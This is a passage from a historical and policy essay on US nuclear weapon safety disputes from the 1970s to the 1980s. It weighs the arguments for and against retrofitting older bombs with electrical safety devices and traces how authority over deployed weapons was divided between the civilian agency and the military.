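ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.000001) ≈ 3,000,000.

The 12 per cent limit is too low, because the 23 exposures were not independent. Five weapons were aboard a B-58 bomber that slid off a taxiway and burned at Bunker Hill, Indiana, in 1964, and we learn less from several bombs in one fire than from the same number in separate fires. If the 23 exposures were equivalent to only ten independent ones, the limit would rise to 26 per cent. Any early bombs whose nuclear material was stored separately should not be counted.

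Like the thirty accidents, the 23 fires do little to settle a ten-thousandfold disagreement about the risk. Even if the risk had been one in 100 in each fire, there would have been a 79 per cent chance of a clean record. An official who had thought one in 100 and one in a million equally likely should therefore lower the probability of the higher figure only from 50 per cent to 44.

The burned components mattered more than their small number suggests because the argument for a very low risk had always relied on engineering assumptions: that the solder would melt, the board would insulate, and the switch would stay in place. Once those assumptions had failed in the laboratory, a clean accident record was too short to show on its own that the risk was very low.

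### The case that the risk was small

People who thought Sandia was exaggerating had some good arguments. No US nuclear weapon has detonated by accident, and Drell's panel for the House Armed Services Committee added that no accident had dispersed plutonium since 1968. The panel commended both departments and praised the services' "extreme care and high professionalism." A weapon's safety depends partly on how people handle it, which Sandia's tests could not measure.

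Accidents had also become much rarer. Of the 32 on the official list, 31 had happened by the end of 1968. The yearly risk of a nuclear detonation is the chance of an accident that year multiplied by the chance that an accident causes a detonation. If one serious accident a decade after 1968 involved an old bomb, with a one in 100 chance of a detonation, the yearly risk would be one in 1,000. If the bomb met the Walske limit, it would be one in 10 million.

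The War Zone used an online model to estimate that a 1.45-megaton B28 exploding at Grand Forks could have killed more than 60,000 people, not counting later deaths. If the chance of such an explosion were one in 1,000 each year, the average would be 60 deaths a year. At the Walske limit, it would be less than one death in a century. Both sides could accept this arithmetic and still disagree about how dangerous the bombs were, because neither could show which probability was correct.

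According to Schlosser, a 1980 Air Force study rejected Sandia's claim that the older weapons were unpredictable in accidents. If the study was right, most of the Fowler letter's argument fails. But the same study recommended speeding up the planned retrofit of the B28 and, until then, taking "extraordinary steps" to prevent fires near the unmodified bombs. A bomb that behaved predictably and safely in a fire would not seem to need such precautions. Perhaps the reviewers thought the claim was overstated in general but true of the B28. Schlosser says the Air Force followed neither recommendation, though Stevens mentions later improvements in firefighting at bomber bases and in engine-starting procedures.

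Opponents of the weapons laboratories made a different criticism. In *No Design Changes Are Warranted*, written for the activist group Tri-Valley CAREs, Greg Mello (1995) argued that safety had become an excuse for funding weapons work. He estimated very roughly that a nuclear weapon accident was about a million times less likely to kill someone than other kinds of accident. He argued that spending on safer warheads would bring several orders of magnitude less benefit than other federal safety spending.

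Mello is right that a government that wants to save lives should compare what each programme can achieve for its cost. But the numbers are for the stockpile of 1995. By then the government had retired most of the weapons in Fowler's table, and Mello regarded accidental electrical firing as a solved problem because the remaining old weapons without ENDS were being phased out. This is an argument against improving weapons that already had ENDS, but it does not show that the danger was negligible in 1974.

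### Kidder's grades

Members of Congress asked Ray Kidder, a Livermore physicist, for an independent assessment of the weapons' safety. His public report, *Assessment of the Safety of U.S. Nuclear Weapons* (Kidder 1991), graded each warhead on three design features: ENDS (which Kidder calls enhanced electrical isolation), IHE, and a fire-resistant pit (a metal shell meant to contain molten plutonium in a fuel fire). The table gives the grades for weapons that had entered the stockpile, including some already retired.

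| Grade | Features | Weapons |
|---|---|---|
| A | All three | B83 bomb; W84 cruise missile warhead; W87 (MX missile) |
| B | ENDS and IHE | B61-3, 4, 7 and 10 bombs; W80-0 and W80-1 cruise missile warheads; W85 (Pershing II) |
| C+ | "Improved safety" | W56-4 (Minuteman II); W79 artillery shell |
| C | ENDS | B61-5 bomb; W76 and W88 (Trident); W78 (Minuteman III) |
| C− | Incomplete ENDS | B28-0 and 1 bombs; B53-1 bomb |
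| D | None of the three | B43, B57-1 and 2, B61-0 and B61-2 bombs; W69 (SRAM-A); W48 artillery shell; W50 (Pershing 1A); W62 (Minuteman III); W68 (Poseidon); W70 (Lance); W71 (Spartan) |

Kidder gave no grade to the W33, an artillery shell whose two parts were safe when crews stored them separately.

Nearly all the bombs that Fowler had wanted to retrofit, retire or replace are in the bottom two rows, as is the W69. Apart from the Lance warheads, every weapon with a D had already been retired or was due to be. A D meant that a weapon had no modern protection against plutonium scatter or accidental nuclear detonation. The grades record design features and do not measure the chance of an accident or of a detonation. The W88 on the new Trident missile got only a C because it lacked IHE and a fire-resistant pit, which makes it more likely to scatter plutonium than a B61-7, but it had the electrical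 protection whose absence had worried Fowler.

Kidder also thought the military could make up for some missing safety features by changing how it handled the weapons. About 84 per cent of recorded accidents had involved aircraft. He proposed that in peacetime nobody should transport nuclear weapons by air, keep them on aircraft near active runways, or refuel an aircraft or start its engines with such weapons aboard or nearby. These restrictions would have kept the bombs and missiles away from the fire at Grand Forks. They would also have ended quick reaction alert, since bombers that had to take off within minutes could not wait for crews to load them.

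## How strong were the objections about cost, reliability and readiness?

The worry that a retrofit would make weapons less reliable was based on real failures, but in devices unlike the ones Sandia wanted to install. The arguments about cost and readiness were reasonable up to a point. Somebody could have estimated where that point was, but apparently nobody tried. Some of the other objections were more about protecting budgets or reputations than about the weapons.

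### Cost

The Defense Nuclear Agency, which supported the armed services on nuclear weapons, warned that a retrofit programme would be costly and that it "in all probability will reduce funds available for future weapons". Schlosser, who quotes this warning, also reports that Peurifoy estimated the cost at about $100,000 per weapon, while the White House budget office estimated it at $360 million for the two types of bomb the Air Force used most. The two estimates agree if the budget office was counting about 3,600 bombs.

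The agency was probably right that new weapons would suffer. Peurifoy put the civilian agency's weapons budget at an average of about $5.1 billion a year from 1948 to 1989, in 2010 dollars. If the $360 million was in roughly 1979 dollars, it equals about $1.1 billion in 2010 dollars, or a fifth of an average year's budget. Retrofitting all seven types on Fowler's first list at the same average price would have cost about three-quarters of a year's budget, or about 7 per cent of each year's budget over the decade he proposed. These sums are noticeable, but in 1979 the Air Force was planning to spend at least $10 billion fitting B-52s with cruise missiles.

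The way the government paid for warheads probably mattered more than the amount. The services decided what they needed, but the civilian agency paid. Peurifoy called the military "a customer who had no budget responsibility". A service that accepted an old bomb with improved safety instead of a new one gave up something it wanted and saved no money of its own.

Livermore made a different complaint about cost, that ENDS was pricing new weapons "out of the market". By mid-1977 the B77, the new bomb that Fowler had counted on to replace several old ones, had become extremely expensive, and Livermore blamed ENDS. According to Stevens, later reviews traced the cost to the many new technologies throughout the design, and ENDS was a convenient scapegoat. Stevens had helped to create ENDS, so this account is partisan, and it gives no breakdown of the costs. But it is consistent with the judgement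 of Drell's panel that ENDS was relatively inexpensive.

Was $360 million too much? Suppose, purely for illustration, that an accidental nuclear explosion would cost $50 billion. The retrofit pays for itself if it cuts the total chance of such an explosion, over the bombs' remaining years in service, by

$360 million / $50 billion = 0.0072,

or about 0.7 percentage points. If one serious accident involving these bombs happened in that time, the retrofit would break even at a chance of detonation of about one in 140. At one in 100 it would save $500 million on average. If the bombs already met the Walske limit of one in a million, it would save at most $50,000.

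So an official who believed that the risk was tiny could reject the retrofit on cost without being careless. But $50 billion is a low estimate of the loss from an explosion. If 60,000 people died, as in the estimate for Grand Forks, that would be little more than $800,000 per death, with nothing for property, decontamination or the chance of war. If the loss were $500 billion, the break-even risk would fall to about one in 1,400 per accident. To say that the retrofit cost too much, an official had to be fairly confident that the risk was lower than that, and the accident record was too short to justify such confidence.

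According to Schlosser, the Defense Department's position was that "the magnitude of the safety problems is not readily apparent". That was true, but it was also not apparent that the problems were small. Gordon Moe, a former Sandia engineer who chaired a safety review for the Energy Department in 1988, said he could not imagine the Defense Department comparing the cost of a retrofit with the cost of an accident unless the Secretary of Defense ordered it to.

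Some safety improvements did cost too much for what they offered. John Deutch, a senior Pentagon official, told a House panel in 1993 that putting IHE into the W88 warhead would not be worth more than $3 billion. Mello, who wanted an optimum level of weapon safety rather than a maximum, cited this testimony. Harvey and Michalowski (1994), in *Nuclear Weapons Safety: The Case of Trident*, estimated that safer Trident missiles and warheads would take several billion dollars and a few nuclear tests. But these changes involved the explosive or the missile's propellant and were meant to prevent plutonium dispersal. Mello described changes to a weapon's electrical safety system as relatively routine. The budget office's price for two bomb types was about an eighth of Deutch's figure for one warhead, and it would have paid for protection against accidental nuclear detonation, which is worse than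 plutonium dispersal.

### Reliability

A safety device can fail in a way that would block a detonation the president has ordered. Such failures were widespread in the W47, the warhead of the Polaris submarine missile. In a 1958 test, setting off the warhead's explosive at a single point produced a nuclear yield equivalent to about 100 tons of TNT, while the later standard for one-point safety allows four pounds.

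A moratorium on nuclear tests began that year, so the Livermore laboratory's designers could not develop a core that was safe in itself. They added a mechanical safing device instead, as Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987) explain in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability*. A neutron-absorbing wire filled the hollow core and would have stifled any chain reaction. A small motor was supposed to pull the wire out as the warhead armed. But the wire tended to become brittle in storage and could then snap or jam on the way out, leaving the warhead a dud.

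By later estimates, between half and three-quarters of the warheads would have failed. Schlosser writes that Livermore spent four years trying and failing to repair the safety mechanism, and that the furious Navy had to have every warhead replaced. A safety device may therefore have disabled much of the American submarine deterrent for part of the 1960s. Officers who remembered this had good reason to be wary when engineers proposed another safety device.

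The services' second bad experience was with electronic locks. In the 1960s the government began fitting some weapons with permissive action links, which keep a weapon from arming until someone enters a code. The batteries in early models tended to run down without warning, and then nobody could unlock the weapon.

How much reliability would ENDS have cost? Both strong links must open for a bomb to work, so each one's failure rate counts against the bomb. The W47 shows what happens if that rate is terrible. Suppose instead that a strong link failed to open once in 1,000 times, and that the rest of the bomb worked 95 per cent of the time. The chance that the whole bomb worked would be

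0.95 × 0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 0.948,

a loss of about 0.2 percentage points. Out of 500 bombs, one more would fail. The one in 1,000 is an assumption, but engineers can check it by operating many strong links, because the test needs no nuclear explosion and does not destroy the weapon. The designers of the W47 device had put a moving part inside the nuclear core at a time when they could not test the result.

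The reliability objection is stronger against IHE. Installing it in an old weapon means replacing the explosive around the core, which can have unexpected effects. Miller and colleagues report that the explosive in the W68, the warhead of the Poseidon submarine missile, was decomposing and damaging the detonators, so Livermore rebuilt each warhead with a more stable explosive. The laboratory had tested a version of the warhead with that explosive during development, but a test of the rebuilt warhead still gave a lower yield than its designers expected, and years later they could not say why. Miller and colleagues were arguing against limits on nuclear testing, which gave them a reason to stress such surprises, but the W68 result is hard to dismiss. By leaving IHE out of his retrofit request, Fowler avoided the best-supported part of the reliability objection.

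The Defense Department's own rules also weakened the reliability objection. They listed each warhead's requirements in order of priority, and designers had to follow that order when two requirements conflicted. By 1987 nuclear safety was first, and operational reliability was fourth, after size and weight and the prevention of plutonium dispersal. Designers were still supposed to sacrifice as little reliability as they could, but a small loss was not a sufficient reason to refuse a safety device.

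The Air Force's inspector general asked a consultant, Harold Smith, to check Sandia's finding that older weapons would behave unpredictably in severe accidents. Smith replied that they would predictably become duds, because short circuits to ground would cut off power to the sensitive parts. He therefore saw a problem of reliability and not of nuclear safety. Stevens calls this "incredibly naïve", and Spray's tests had already undermined the assumption about short circuits. Smith later became the Pentagon's senior official for atomic energy and told Congress in 1994 that the stockpile was becoming safer and more reliable "simply because we are retiring older weapons". That statement fits Sandia's view better than his earlier one, though it does not strictly contradict what he said before, since older weapons could also scatter plutonium.

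### Readiness

A bomber crew on quick reaction alert had minutes to get off the ground, and under that pressure they could forget any new arming step or get it wrong. The aircraft might need new wiring and controls, and the bombs would be unavailable while technicians worked on them. When the government proposed electronic locks, the Joint Chiefs of Staff stated this concern as a general rule: "No single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness."

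Peurifoy thought the Air Force's position was more limited. According to his notes, it supported new safety devices if they did not require changes to aircraft already in service, extra actions by the crew, or Air Force money. An ENDS retrofit failed the first condition because existing aircraft had no equipment to send the unique signal. Reliability is not among the conditions, which suggests it was not the main obstacle, at least in Peurifoy's experience.

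That problem turned out to have a cheap solution. Strategic Air Command eventually agreed to put electronic locks in its bombs, which required new control boxes in the cockpits. Sandia was to produce the boxes under a contract with the Energy Department, and Peurifoy quietly had a unique signal generator put in them. This trick met the Air Force's conditions. It would not have worked in 1974, when Strategic Air Command still refused the locks, but it showed that engineers could keep the change to the aircraft small by combining it with other work.

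The work would probably also have taken few bombs out of service at any one time. The two cost estimates imply a total of 3,600 bombs. If technicians spread the work over six years and kept each bomb for a month, they would handle 600 bombs a year and have about 50 at a time, or 1.4 per cent of the total. A commander could still object to losing particular bombs at a particular base, and sending them to a factory would add transport risks. Moe thought that withdrawing weapons would have been a much bigger operational problem in the 1970s and early 1980s, when there were far more of them.

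The F-4 fighter-bomber was a practical test of the readiness argument. It was too old to have the equipment that would send the B61-5 bomb its arming signals after take-off, so the Air Force had required Sandia to put a switch on the outside of the bomb that could bypass one of its two safing components. Fowler had wanted overrides of this kind to stay switched off. In late 1977 the Air Force proposed safety rules under which crews would set the switch to bypass when they loaded the bomb and leave it there throughout the alert.

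The bypassed component was supposed to stop stray voltages from the aircraft. In the previous four years, F-4s had had at least five incidents involving such faults, and in one of them the fault had operated a safety component in a bomb. After a review at an air base in West Germany, Leon Smith of Sandia concluded that crews could still meet their deadline if they set the bypass at the last opportunity before take-off. The reviewers still recommended the Air Force's rules, although, if Smith was right, the Air Force could have had the protection for nearly all the time on alert without giving up any required readiness.

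Safety can also make readiness easier to maintain, because a government will keep bombs on aircraft beside a runway only while it believes that the bombs will not go off there. *Nuclear Weapon Safety* (1961), a Sandia Corporation study written with the cooperation of Los Alamos and Livermore, accepted that it was easy to gain safety by giving up readiness. But it said that careful design could often avoid the loss, and that more safety "may make a higher degree of readiness tenable".

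The B28 had already shown that a safety fault could reduce readiness and that a retrofit could restore it. During the test moratorium, according to Miller and colleagues, analysts found that an accident that set off the bomb's explosive at one point might cause a nuclear yield. The government slowed production drastically, and Strategic Air Command put missions in Europe on hold at a time of high international tension. The bomb was in effect grounded until the laboratories changed to a safer design, which they could do because they had data from an earlier test.

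An actual accident could do more lasting damage, though how much is uncertain. Strategic Air Command cut back airborne alert after Palomares and ended it after Thule, but Stevens notes that the cutback was supposedly due to cost and the growing role of missiles. The Stanford University News Service quotes Harvey and Michalowski as saying that the Trident programme would have survived a major accident at the height of the Cold War but very likely would not have five years later. On that view, officials in 1974 could reasonably have expected to keep their weapons even after a bad accident, but it is harder to believe they could have kept hydrogen bombs on alert at American air bases after one of the bombs had exploded at a base.

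The Joint Chiefs had a better case against locks than against ENDS. Sandia Corporation warned that an enemy might use a system for controlling weapons from a distance to disable many of them. The unique signal in ENDS is not a secret authorisation code that a headquarters might fail to send. In 1967 Jack Howard had urged the physicist Edward Teller to think carefully before mixing safety devices with devices against unauthorised use. The distinction may not have reassured people who had struggled with dead batteries in the locks.

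### Waiting for a replacement

Tom Cook and Al Narath had argued in February 1974 that new weapons would replace the old ones anyway. This can be a good argument, because a retrofit takes time to design, test and carry out. If a replacement is coming next year, the old bombs might be due for retirement by the time they are modified.

If an accidental explosion would cost the same illustrative $50 billion and has a pessimistic one in 1,000 chance of happening each year, each year of waiting costs $50 million on average. At that rate, waiting costs less than the $360 million retrofit for a little over seven years. Waiting fifteen years costs $750 million, about twice the price of the retrofit.

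Now suppose that officials always expect the replacement in five years. In 1975 they compare $250 million of risk with $360 million of work and decide to wait. In 1980 and again in 1985, the replacement has not come but is still expected in five years, so they make the same comparison and wait. Each decision looks reasonable at the time because the comparison leaves out the risk they have already run. Together, the three decisions amount to fifteen years of exposure, which the same officials would have rejected if offered it at the start.

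Each failed forecast that new weapons would replace the old ones was a reason to trust the next one less. The B77 was supposed to replace the B28 and B43, but the government cancelled it in December 1977 because of its cost. In March 1979 the Defense Department endorsed a safer stockpile in principle but still favoured replacement, and it would consider retrofits only if they did not interfere with the production of new weapons. Factory capacity was limited, but Dick Brodie's 1977 plan for Sandia had already scheduled retirements, retrofits and replacements within the capacity that the laboratories and factories were expected to have.

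This reasoning also influenced Sandia. Stevens is certain that the F-4's approaching retirement from its nuclear role was one reason the laboratory did not take its objection to the bypass rules any higher.

By the late 1980s, Moe recalled, the Air Force was saying that only a few unmodified weapons remained and that they would leave the inventory within months. If so, a retrofit would have been pointless, but taking the weapons off alert at once would also have meant giving up only a few months of alert duty. A commander who said a weapon was nearly obsolete but too important to take off alert needed to explain why those months mattered so much.

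### Relying on procedures

The Air Force's other main argument in those years was that it had improved its procedures and fire control since the Grand Forks fire, so another such fire was very unlikely. Serious accidents were rare after 1968, which gave this argument some support. Stan Spray thought the Defense Department believed it already had enough safety and needed more ability to fight.

But procedures depend on people following them. The Grand Forks fire began with a badly reassembled fuel strainer, and the Damascus explosion with a dropped socket. In 1961, Sandia Corporation called human behaviour the least understood major factor in nuclear safety and recommended two-person rules, seals on critical switches and strict maintenance regulations. It did not think that procedures could replace design, because accidents also involve unintended fires and impacts.

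Some procedures are very effective. Between 1973 and 1977 a study group examined how ERDA, the civilian weapons agency, transported nuclear weapons. It found that crashes at take-off and landing were the main source of accident conditions that a weapon could not withstand, and ERDA stopped sending weapons by air. The analysts compared the estimated risk before and after each possible measure, along with its cost, so they could recommend this change without a precise figure for the risk. Stevens, who devised the method, suggested in 1973 that it could also apply to accidental nuclear detonation. From such a comparison, the Air Force might have learned whether to spend the next million dollars on fire engines or on strong links.

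The most effective procedures, like those Kidder proposed, would have ended quick reaction alert. It would have been inconsistent for the Air Force to rely on procedures alone while refusing every procedure that interfered with alert. ENDS was attractive because it would have protected bombs while they remained on the aircraft.

### Admitting past mistakes

Cook and Narath also said that recommending a retrofit would suggest that Sandia had been imperfect. This argument was about the laboratory's reputation and offered no evidence that the old bombs were safe. If it had any force, it weighed most heavily against fixing the most serious faults. Their complaint that retrofits would take resources from more challenging research was mostly about what the laboratory preferred to do. It had some merit, since research had produced ENDS, but that research didn't make the bombs on alert any safer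 until somebody installed ENDS in them.

A more sympathetic version of the reputation argument is that the services needed to trust the laboratories and might stop trusting one that kept finding fault with its own products. Experience gave this fear little support. The AEC had already stopped production of the W72, the warhead of the Walleye guided bomb, and recalled finished units after an internal review found them deficient in accident conditions. Sandia was still dissatisfied with the W72 in 1974, but the recall had not ended its work on bombs.

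In June 1975 officials at Los Alamos and Livermore wrote jointly to their sponsor in Washington that new analysis had shown there "may be a problem" with a possible nuclear detonation among weapons in storage. Stevens compares this to whistleblowing, because critics could have treated it as an admission that the laboratories had done their work badly. The government responded with a study of storage arrangements that lasted until September 1977, and both laboratories continued designing warheads.

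## Who could order a change to a deployed weapon?

The Secretary of Defense or the president could order the service that held a weapon to change it, or the service could agree to a change itself. Sandia could only recommend changes. The civilian agency above Sandia could argue for them within the government, but by 1974 the military held both the weapons on alert and the cockpit equipment that armed them.

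### Custody and money

In the early years the AEC kept the bombs' nuclear capsules, and the services could have them only if the president told the AEC's chairman to release them. This control was partly a formality even then, because the military commanded the national storage sites and the AEC's custodian at each was a junior civil servant whom Stevens calls a "resident guest". According to Schlosser, the site at Killeen, Texas, had eleven AEC employees and five hundred military staff in 1950.

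Sealed-pit weapons had no separate capsule for a custodian to hold back. In February 1959 the services took custody of all the hydrogen bombs at their own bases, and the AEC kept only the weapons at its own sites. A presidential memorandum of May 1961 made the Defense Department responsible for identifying and resolving safety problems with the weapons it held. The AEC was to take part in considering those problems but had no right to decide how to resolve them.

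The civilian agency paid for the warheads the services requested, but the services paid for the cockpit control boxes, which Sandia designed. In the late 1950s Carl Carlson, the Sandia physicist who had estimated the risk of a spontaneous detonation, found two faults in the box that almost every nuclear-armed aircraft carried. A crew could arm a bomb with two simple switch movements, and if a bomb had armed itself, they could not make it safe again without first reactivating a power switch. Sandia designed a better box, which the services at first declined to pay for. Strategic Air Command began fitting it in 1958, but Stevens does not explain what changed the services' minds.

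Retrofitting the bombs with ENDS required money from two departments, because both the bomb and the cockpit had to change. It also required the consent of the service that held the bombs. Either department or the service could block the retrofit without anyone having to declare the old bombs safe.

Sandia's managers were also used to treating the services' delivery dates as absolute. The dates came from a stockpile plan the president approved every year. In 1954 Del Olson, an engineer at the laboratory, told a vice president that trouble with a bomb's arm/safe switch threatened the schedule. The vice president made clear that a late delivery was unacceptable. Stevens took this to mean that some loss of safety was acceptable instead. Olson's group fixed the switch in time.

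### A signature on new weapons

Peurifoy's one real power was to block new weapons. No new bomb or warhead could enter the stockpile until Sandia formally released it, and as director of weapon development he had to sign the release. Schlosser reports that Peurifoy refused to sign for any weapon that lacked the new safety devices.

This worked because the Air Force could not get its new bomb without Peurifoy's signature, so wanting the bomb on time gave it a reason to resolve his safety concerns. But a B28FI that had been in the stockpile since 1962 needed no further signature. The Air Force could keep using it while the argument continued, so delay suited anyone who did not want a retrofit.

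The AEC had similar power over weapons still in production, as its recall of the W72 had shown. None of this power was very secure. Stevens points out that Sandia had no formal charter giving it authority over how a weapon is armed or kept safe. In 1979 the Livermore laboratory announced that it would put its own safety device in the W84, a cruise missile warhead. By late 1981 Livermore's project leader was trying to replace the remaining Sandia strong link as well.

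A retrofit could go quickly when the user wanted one. In January 1958 an Air Force safety group reviewed the W49, a warhead for the first long-range missiles. The group noted that anyone who understood the circuits could detonate the warhead, and proposed to rely on guards. Peurifoy, then a section supervisor, responded at once by having a pair of motion-sensing switches put into the arming circuit, and by August 1959 Sandia had supplied the Air Force with modification kits. According to Stevens, who worked on the project, this happened because the Air Force group endorsed the switches on their merits. The Army, which was to use the same warhead, never accepted that it needed the switches. In 1974 Peurifoy was more senior and had much better test data, but this time the Air Force had not raised the problem itself.

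### Who sat on the safety groups

In 1957 the Air Force set up the first permanent group to study nuclear weapon safety. A colonel chaired it, and every member except one from Sandia was an officer. Most of the officers represented commands that would fly, store or move the weapons. The next year the Army proposed a similar group, in which it would hold five of the seven seats and the chairman would report to its Chief of Ordnance. The AEC objected because the Army wanted to place its safety reviewers under the committees that coordinated each weapon's development. The AEC thought that people whose main job was to finish a project should not also judge its safety.

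The AEC was less firm about its own vote. Brigadier General Alfred Starbird, who ran its weapons division, ruled that its representative should help the Air Force group but not vote. Sandia's president, Jim McRae, wanted a full vote for the laboratory. Under a compromise reached by 1960, the AEC's Albuquerque office got one vote on each group, and Sandia sent a nonvoting technical adviser. The two were supposed to settle their differences privately and present a common position. A Sandia engineer who saw a danger therefore had to persuade the one civilian member to take up the case and win over the officers in the group.

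A Defense Department directive of June 1960 made these groups permanent in all three services. Its goal was "maximum safety consistent with operational requirements". Stevens says people read this as a decided tilt towards safety. Thirty years later, the House Armed Services Committee panel quoted nearly the same phrase to show that safety had come second to military needs. The wording supports either reading, because its effect depends on who sets the operational requirements, and the service set them.

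Members who lost a vote could put a minority opinion in the report. Between 1960 and 1975 the civilian member submitted more than 90 per cent of these opinions. In about 30 per cent of all cases at least one officer joined in, usually the one from Field Command, which served all the armed forces and had its offices next door to Sandia. Stevens thought that only three votes counted: the AEC's, Field Command's, and one for all the other officers together. By that count, the AEC and Field Command could win two to one even when they were heavily outvoted in the group. This is generous to the minority, but a minority opinion could reach people above the group.

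One such opinion did change a weapon in service. In 1970 three members of a group reviewing the Polaris A3 submarine missile warned that a knowledgeable sailor might get through the metal shields around the launch circuits and launch a missile. The Navy offered some immediate fixes, and two of the three withdrew their objections. The third, Dick Shay of the AEC, did not. With help from Sandia's metallurgists, he showed how easily someone could cut through the shield, and his superiors sent him to brief Carl Walske, the chairman of the MLC. The Navy eventually had to change hardware and procedures across the fleet, which cost millions of dollars.

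Other minority opinions did not win majority support. In 1983 the Army wanted crews of its Pershing II missile to practise the countdown to one second before launch, using missiles with live warheads and motor igniters installed. The warhead's electronic lock would stay shut. The Army wanted the practice because many failures in practice launches of the previous model had come from human error in the countdown. Stevens thought the idea absurd and drafted a statement that the protection against detonation and unauthorised launch would be inadequate. The group rejected his statement by five votes to two, with only the civilian member and the officer from Field Command supporting it.

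### Two sets of standards

The safety groups did not necessarily use the Walske criteria. The 1960 directive required "positive measures" to prevent a nuclear yield in an accident, but gave no figure. At the 1972 meeting about the Safeguard antimissile system, Stevens offered to pass Sandia's data on accidents to the Army's designers. Julian Pulley, who chaired the Army's safety committee, called the offer irrelevant. Walske grimaced when Pulley said that the committee judged weapons by the directive and did not recognise the numerical limits Walske had written.

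Sandia was therefore designing warheads to a limit of one in a million while the committee that reviewed the complete weapon was asking a different question. The Army's project office had taken a third approach, applying Walske's limit to the warhead alone and a looser limit to the whole system to allow for the risk from the Army's own arming equipment.

Pulley's committee was willing to oppose its own service and had just done so unanimously. But its four preliminary studies of the system, held between 1965 and 1971, had no official status, and by 1972 the Army had not acted on most of their hundred or so recommendations. The project changed only after Walske ordered his special assessment. He gave the job to a separate group, which avoided an argument with Pulley about standards. The group also found some conditions in which nobody could predict how the hardware would behave and which the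 designers could not correct in time. To deal with these, new rules forbade crews to connect the warhead until the missile was about to be lowered into its silo.

Walske also tried to make such late discoveries less likely. Each new weapon had a project officers' group, which coordinated development between the service and the laboratories. He required these groups to have a safety subcommittee, and he assigned a member of his staff to read their reports for early signs of trouble.

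Polaris and Safeguard both changed because the disputes over them reached Walske at the Pentagon and he sided with the engineers. By the time of the Fowler letter, Don Cotter held Walske's post. Cotter rejected the letter's main finding, and the only obvious person above him Sandia could appeal to was the Secretary of Defense.

### The civilian agency's own reluctance

The AEC also had a check on the safety rules that each weapon needed before a service could deploy it. A safety group proposed the rules, and the service and the Joint Chiefs approved them. The AEC maintained that the rules then required its agreement, while the Defense Department maintained that it only had to consult the AEC. The Secretary of Defense could in any case approve interim rules when deployment was urgent. In the early years, the AEC usually sent a team, with a voting member from Sandia, to watch a military unit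 at work before agreeing to the rules, but by 1968 it had almost stopped doing so.

Stevens had fought to keep the option, and he used it in 1978 for the F-4 fighter, whose crews were going to bypass a safety component of the B61-5 bomb. Sandia, the Energy Department's own laboratory, had written to the department's weapons division in December 1977 to object to the bypass. The division apparently took offence and told Sandia to send any future comments through the Albuquerque office, which had already approved interim rules without consulting Sandia. Jack Howard, the laboratory's executive vice president, protested by telex that the department's approach could leave safety rules without a civilian signature. His draft called this "unfortunate if not illegal", but Stevens persuaded him to change the last words to "contrary to statutory intent".

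The head of the weapons division was a serving general. Starbird and Graves came from the Army, and in 1990 the House Armed Services Committee panel noted that the equivalent post still had to go to an active-duty general or admiral. The panel thought the department should choose the most qualified person, military or civilian. An officer in that post could stand up to the services, but he presumably expected to return to one of them.

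### How the two-agency principle weakened

The law that abolished the AEC also required a study of whether to move the whole nuclear weapons programme to the Defense Department. Gordon Moe, a former Sandia engineer, directed the study in 1975 and 1976. Cotter and Peurifoy, who disagreed about most things, both saw safety and control as the decisive issue. If the programme moved, the department that wanted weapons ready for use would be the only judge of whether they were safe. Moe commissioned a paper on this from Stevens and Marv Gustavson of Livermore, and their phrase "dual judgment" became the usual name for the principle that both the Defense Department and the civilian agency must judge safety. The final report kept the programme in civilian hands, largely because of this argument.

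The principle was formally accepted just as the institutions behind it were disappearing. Weapons were a lower priority at ERDA and then the Department of Energy, which had many other concerns, than they had been at the AEC. In 1977 Congress abolished its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had overseen and defended the AEC. Some of the senior people who had cared most about safety retired. Stevens blames a combination of such changes for the decline and says he saw no sign of a conspiracy.

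Moe believed that a strong AEC might have forced the retrofits through, as it had helped force electronic locks on the services in the 1960s. This is plausible for the late 1970s, but it does not explain what happened in 1974, because the AEC still existed that April, when Graves listened to Fowler and Peurifoy and did nothing.

In the autumn of 1977 Cotter abolished most of the MLC's military staff posts to save money. The number of officers working on nuclear safety fell from three to one, and the remaining post dropped from colonel to lieutenant colonel. Five years earlier, Walske had relied on this staff to spot safety problems while a weapon was still in development. Cotter's successor, James Wade, kept the smaller staff. More of the work passed to "action officers" in the individual services, who coordinated papers and could delay one by refusing to agree to it.

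The Army's action officer for safety was Joe Luger, a retired colonel who openly said the Energy Department had no business with weapons in military custody. He had a good opportunity to act on this view because Henry Kissinger, as national security adviser, had cancelled the 1961 presidential memorandum in a general clear-out of old directives, even though the AEC asked to keep it. The AEC sent the Pentagon a draft replacement in March 1974. Two years later Pentagon staff suggested a memorandum of understanding between the two agencies instead, and work on the AEC's draft stopped.

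The Energy Department did not get a formal Pentagon version until May 1978. By then Luger had supplied wording that, according to Stevens, would have made the department entirely subordinate on safety. Sandia objected strongly, and Major General Joseph Bratton, who then ran the department's weapons division, personally helped rewrite the text. The Pentagon's version was still circulating among action officers long afterwards.

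Stevens opposed Luger in this dispute, and his account of Luger's "antics" is hardly impartial. He also says that the Army's deputy chief of staff for operations endorsed what Luger wrote. This suggests that Luger's resistance reflected Army policy more than personal stubbornness, although he pursued that policy with unusual energy.

The Defense and Energy Departments signed a memorandum that took effect on 17 January 1983. It said that they shared responsibility for safety, and that the Energy Department would "participate" in considering problems with weapons in military custody. It repeated some of the 1961 memorandum's wording verbatim. After about thirteen years of negotiation, the Energy Department had regained the right to be heard on these problems but still had no authority to decide what to do about them.

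### The Burned Board briefings

Sandia's engineers could not order a retrofit, so they tried to convince the people who could. The Burned Board briefings began in 1975 in a secluded hall at the laboratory. Stan Spray showed visitors his damaged weapon parts, so they could see the evidence without having to follow a calculation.

Cotter and Graves were among the first to see the exhibit and were probably the two officials best placed to act on it. Their furious reaction showed the weakness of relying on a briefing, which either official could walk out of without answering the evidence because no rule required a written reply.

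Stevens estimated that by mid-1985 the engineers had given about 245 briefings to some 2,200 people over roughly ten years. About 800 of those people came from outside Sandia, including secretaries of the military departments, generals, and chairmen of the MLC. By 1990 the total audience had reached some 5,000, so the engineers had briefed more people in those five years than in the previous ten.

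These figures measure effort better than influence. Nearly two-thirds of the people briefed by 1985 worked for Sandia. Outsiders came irregularly. A list in Peurifoy's papers of senior officials briefed at the laboratory has many names for 1975, none for 1976, and one each for 1977 and 1978. Officers and political appointees also changed jobs every few years, so a general whom Spray persuaded might leave before he could act. The Energy Department's office for stockpile planning had at least three directors in a decade.

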